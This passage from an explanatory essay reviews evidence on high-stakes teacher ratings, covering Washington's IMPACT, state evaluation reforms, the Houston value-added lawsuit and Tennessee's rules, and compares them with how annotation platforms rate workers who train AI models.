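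Value added made up little of most teachers' scores. The district could calculate individual value added only for reading and maths teachers in grades four to eight, about 17 percent of general-education teachers, and it counted for half of their score. For the other 83 percent, classroom observations counted for three-quarters of the score. The rest came from learning goals for the teacher's own students, the principal's view of the teacher's contribution to the school, and a schoolwide value-added figure. A teacher typically had five observations, three by a school administrator and two by an outside expert.

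The district scored each component from 1 to 4 and multiplied the weighted average by 100. If a maths teacher's value-added component fell from 3 to 2, the total fell by 50 points, which could take the teacher from a safe 280 to 230, where the teacher faced a threat of dismissal. If a first-grade teacher's students learned less, the score would fall only if observers noticed or the students missed their goals.

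### Who left and who improved

The district dismissed an average of 3.8 percent of teachers a year for low ratings. Among teachers with a first "minimally effective" rating, 30 percent left by choice, compared with 13 percent of those with higher ratings. But weak teachers are more likely to leave in other districts too, so this gap doesn't show that the ratings caused them to leave.

Dee and Wyckoff therefore used regression discontinuity, comparing teachers just below a cut-off with teachers just above it. Teachers who scored below 250 points faced dismissal, although luck could easily explain the difference between 249 and 251. Teachers just above and just below 250 should have had about the same luck, so the comparison also avoids mistaking a rebound from bad luck for improvement.

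First-year ratings had no clear effect at the cut-off of 250. Effects appeared with the second year's ratings, which came out in the summer when the district first dismissed people for two low ratings in a row. Teachers just below the cut-off were about 11 percentage points less likely to return than those just above it. About 20 percent of those just above it left, so the threat of dismissal increased departures by more than half.

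Teachers who stayed despite the threat scored about 12.6 points higher the next year than they would have without it. Near the bottom of the effective range, that gain would move a teacher from the 10th percentile to the 15th. It is also about half of what a new teacher typically gains in the first three years.

At the upper cut-off, the prospect of a permanent raise increased the next year's score by about 11 points. This result is less certain, because the effect was smaller and not statistically significant when Dee and Wyckoff looked only at teachers who scored close to 350. Bonuses alone had mostly failed elsewhere. In a randomised trial in Nashville, for instance, offering maths teachers up to $15,000 for their students' results had no detectable effect on those results. Washington also offered coaching, used several measures, and seemed likely to keep its system.

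Improvement under IMPACT is measured by IMPACT's own scores, which principals could have inflated for teachers they knew might lose their jobs. But *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff, 2019) reports that scores from principals and outside observers rose by similar amounts, and that some of the improvement among threatened teachers was in value added. Another possibility is that the teachers who stayed were those who already expected to do better.

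The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal service that reviews education research, decided that the 2013 paper did not meet its standards because the paper lacked the information needed to check whether departures had made the two groups different. The missing information is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the result is wrong.

Comparing teachers near a cut-off also can't show whether students were better off overall. Dee and colleagues cite a separate study by Adnot and others that found the replacements for low-rated teachers were substantially better at raising achievement. According to Education Next's *D.C.’s high-stakes teacher evaluations raise teacher quality, student achievement* (2017), 90 percent of the turnover among low-performing teachers was in high-poverty schools. Students there gained most from good replacements and would have lost most if the district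 hadn't found them.

In 2012–13 the district reduced the weight of individual value added from 50 to 35 percent, partly because teachers were anxious about it, and dropped the schoolwide figure. It also raised its standards by rating teachers who scored 250 to 299 "developing" and dismissing those who received three such ratings in a row. When the city changed its tests in 2014–15, the district left value added out of the scores for two years.

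The threat of dismissal still had a large effect. The University of Virginia's Batten School reports that a "minimally effective" rating under the later rules made teachers about 11 percentage points less likely to return, an increase in departures of around 40 percent. IMPACT is therefore good evidence that ratings with serious consequences can change a workforce, but much weaker evidence for value added, because most of the teachers had no value-added scores.

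### From one city to 44 states

Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, DC, reformed their teacher evaluation systems. Because they did so in different years, Bleiberg and colleagues could compare changes in students' results between states that had reformed and states that had not yet done so. They found no average effect on maths or English scores, high school graduation or college enrolment. Their 2025 published version rules out average gains as small as 0.017 standard deviations in test scores and 1.2 percentage points in graduation and enrolment. Results were similar on a national test that has no consequences for teachers.

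Even a successful reform might have had only a small effect. Earlier simulations suggested that dismissing, based on their value added, 10 to 20 percent of teachers in their first or second year would raise scores by 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations. The published result rules out a gain of 0.02 but not one of 0.01.

Few places dismissed close to that many teachers. Nationally, fewer than 1 percent received an unsatisfactory rating under the new systems. In a survey of 24 states by Matthew Kraft and Allison Gilmour, cited by Dee and colleagues, most states still rated about 95 percent of teachers effective or better. *Despite Reforms, Most States Allow Teachers to Earn Effective Ratings* (Spaces4Learning, 2017) reports that 30 states required student learning to be a significant part of evaluations, but that the rules in 28 of them let a teacher who scored poorly on it earn an effective rating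 overall.

Suppose a state replaces 1 percent of its teachers, all 0.2 standard deviations below average, with average ones. Scores across the state would rise by 0.002 standard deviations, far too little for the national study to detect. So the study can't show whether dismissing many more teachers would have worked. It does show that the reforms states carried out had little benefit, although schools spend roughly $2 billion a year on teacher evaluation.

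Generous ratings can't be the whole explanation, because the reforms were also supposed to improve teaching through feedback, which can help teachers even if none of them get low ratings. Bleiberg and colleagues point to several other problems. Principals had to do most of the classroom observations, and many lacked the time or subject knowledge to give useful advice. Teachers' unions challenged the systems in more than a dozen states, and some states did little beyond formally complying. Many areas also couldn't easily replace the teachers they lost. Surveys showed that the reforms made teachers feel less secure and less satisfied, and their pay did not rise to compensate.

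These explanations are plausible, but the study couldn't test them against one another. It did test whether better-designed systems had better results. States that adopted at least seven of ten recommended features saw no more improvement than states without reforms.

Six states and districts, including Washington, Dallas and Tennessee, were apparent exceptions. Scores there rose by about 0.09 standard deviations in maths and 0.07 in English. The National Council on Teacher Quality, which favours using test results in evaluations, called this a reason for optimism, but it had singled out these systems as exemplary partly because their results had improved.

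The Hechinger Report says that the reforms worked very well in about six states, that performance fell in six, and that little changed elsewhere. Among 44 states, performance would rise in some and fall in others even if the reforms had no effect. Picking out the successes afterwards is therefore subject to the same winner's curse as picking the top scorers from a group of annotators. The case for Washington's system is stronger because it also rests on the comparisons at the cut-offs.

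The Gates Foundation tried a more concentrated approach in three school districts and four charter-school organisations. Its Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching programme aimed to give more students, especially those from low-income and minority families, access to effective teachers. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018), a report for the research organisation RAND, evaluated the programme through 2015–16.

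THE Journal's *Gates 'Effective Teaching' Initiative Delivers Few Benefits in Face of Failures* (2018) reports that newly hired teachers were no more effective than before, disadvantaged students had no better access to effective teachers, and graduation rates and other student outcomes did not improve. Teachers did find the training useful.

RAND suggested that the programme "succeeded more at measuring teaching effectiveness than at using the information", according to Valdosta State University's *Gates’ Teacher Effectiveness Initiative Fell Short, Study Finds*. Teachers had resisted the use of ratings in decisions about tenure and dismissal. RAND also considered that large improvements might depend on things other than teachers, such as early childhood education and family support. The evaluation doesn't establish which explanation is right, but the first fits the contrast with Washington,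 where low ratings reliably had consequences.

### A score that Houston's teachers couldn't check

Courthouse News reports that soon after Houston's school district introduced its rating system in 2012, it set a goal of dismissing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The district calculated value added with EVAAS, a commercial product from the software company SAS that grew out of William Sanders's Tennessee method.

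SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and did not share them with the district or its teachers, so teachers couldn't recalculate their scores or find out whether a programming mistake or a wrong student record had lowered them. Several teachers and their union sued, arguing that the secrecy denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something protected, such as a public employee's job. According to Education Week, they also claimed that the method put teachers of high-achieving students and English learners at risk of lower scores.

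Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith let the claim about unfair procedure go forward in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). Teachers could not meaningfully check their scores without access to the calculations. Mistakes were also hard to fix because correcting one teacher's score could change the scores of others.

The judge did not find value added invalid, and he rejected the teachers' argument that using it was irrational. The Constitution lets governments use crude measures, so a rating can be legal and still be a poor guide to someone's work. He also did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets, and a district could comply by not basing dismissals on secret scores.

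The case was settled that October without a trial. Houston agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they had no way to verify. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The system had rated one plaintiff, Daniel Santos, ineffective, though he was an award-winning teacher. He had no way to check whether his score was wrong, and the award doesn't prove that it was.

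Publishing the formula would have let a teacher catch a wrong class list or a mistake in the code. It wouldn't have reduced the error rates that come from small classes, or the individual-level bias from the way a principal assigns students, because both can affect a score that the software has calculated correctly.

The American Statistical Association had raised similar concerns in its 2014 statement on value-added models. It advised school systems to report the scores' precision and the assumptions behind them. It also warned that the scores usually measure correlation rather than causation, that they leave out teachers' contributions beyond test results, and that ranking teachers by them can have harmful side effects. It was more positive about using average scores to compare policies or training programmes, where errors in individual ratings matter less.

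The statement said that teachers account for about 1 to 14 percent of the variation in students' test scores, and that most opportunities for improvement are in the wider school system. Critics of value added often quote those percentages, but teachers can matter even if they account for a small share of the variance. If the share is 1 percent, a teacher one standard deviation above average raises scores by 0.1 student standard deviations, and if it is 14 percent, by 0.37.

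Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied that experiments and studies of staff changes had shown that the scores could measure causal effects. That evidence answers the statement's general point about causation, at least on average, but it is still necessary to report how uncertain an individual teacher's score is.

### Where states stand

Tennessee, where Sanders's method first became law, still uses value added to rate teachers. The Tennessee Department of Education's *Teacher Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the current weights for each part of the rating. For teachers with their own growth scores, observation counts for 40 percent, growth for 35 percent and other measures of student achievement for 25 percent. For other teachers, observation counts for 70 percent and a schoolwide or districtwide growth score for 15 percent.

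Ratings on the state's five-point scale are still generous. In 2024, more than three-quarters of teachers got a 4 or 5 overall, while 39 percent got a 4 or 5 on individual growth. Part of the gap is expected, because growth scores compare students' progress with what is typical in the state, whereas an observer can give every teacher a high mark.

Tennessee's rules also tend to push overall ratings up. Districts may let a teacher who scores 4 or 5 for growth use that score as the entire rating if it would raise the result. A growth score that is high by chance can therefore become the whole rating, while one that is low by chance counts for only 35 percent.

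The ratings still affect tenure and pay. To get tenure, a teacher normally needs an overall rating of 4 or 5 in each of the last two years of a five-year probation. In 2024–25, 38 districts used performance in their pay plans, and 23 of them gave bonuses based on overall ratings. But state rules don't require districts to base employment decisions on test data alone. In 2025, 86 percent of teachers surveyed said the process was fair, up from about half in 2012.

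Elsewhere, fewer states require growth measures than in 2015, but the number depends on what counts as a requirement. NCTQ's *Do states require student growth data to be included in teacher evaluations?*, from about 2022, lists 30 states as requiring growth data. They include Nevada, which gave growth a weight of zero in 2021–22, and Texas, which, according to the Tennessee report, allows districts to use student growth but doesn't require it.

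Texas still runs a performance pay programme. Edison (2026) reports in *Texas keeps national certification included in teacher pay program* that the state decided in December to keep national certification as one way for teachers to qualify for a raise, after a review prompted by Republican concerns about diversity policies.

### Ratings on annotation platforms

Annotation platforms often use ratings more directly than schools do. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a worker's approval rate is the share of their submitted tasks that customers accepted. Customers can limit a job to workers above a certain rate, such as 95 percent. They can also reject finished work, which denies the worker payment and lowers their approval rate.

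A simple approval rate is hard on newcomers. Suppose customers have approved 96 of a worker's first 100 tasks, and one customer then rejects a batch of five. The worker's approval rate falls to 91.4 percent, and it takes 75 approvals in a row to bring it back to 95 percent. A worker with 9,600 approvals out of 10,000 would stay at almost 96 percent after the same five rejections. Shrinkage would reduce this problem, but a simple approval rate doesn't include it.

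Mechanical Turk workers can at least see this number and ask the customer to reverse a rejection, although Amazon generally leaves the decision to the customer. Companies that recruit people to train AI models publish much less about how scores affect pay, assignments or removal. Contractors who lose work without being told why, as can happen on the OpenAI projects that Cox described, are in much the same position as Houston's teachers. But they usually can't bring the same due process claim, because the constitutional right applies to governments, not private companies.

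In IMPACT's first year, 85 of the 436 teachers in Dee and Wyckoff's sample who were initially rated "minimally effective" successfully appealed. The next year only 3 of 303 did, apparently because the district had become stricter. An appeals process may therefore rarely change a rating, so a platform should report how often appeals succeed as well as whether workers can make them.

An EU directive on platform work goes further than most company policies. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and entitles the worker to written reasons and a review. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to adopt it. The directive covers only platforms that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It also applies only to work done in the EU, and many annotators live elsewhere.

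No published study appears to have measured whether an AI-training platform's rules for pay, assignments or removal improve its data. The closest evidence is older and comes from simpler tasks. In 2014, Eyal Peer, Joachim Vosgerau and Alessandro Acquisti found that Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates above 95 percent paid more attention and gave better survey data than those with low rates. This suggests that approval rates helped predict data quality, but it doesn't show that excluding people made the remaining workers more careful, or that the same cut-off would work for judging chatbot answers.

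A platform could copy the Washington study to test whether warnings affect the quality of later work. It could warn everyone who scores below a cut-off, then have experts check a random sample of later work from people just below and just above it, without telling the experts who was warned. The platform would have to keep assigning items to the people it warned, or there would be no later work from them to compare.
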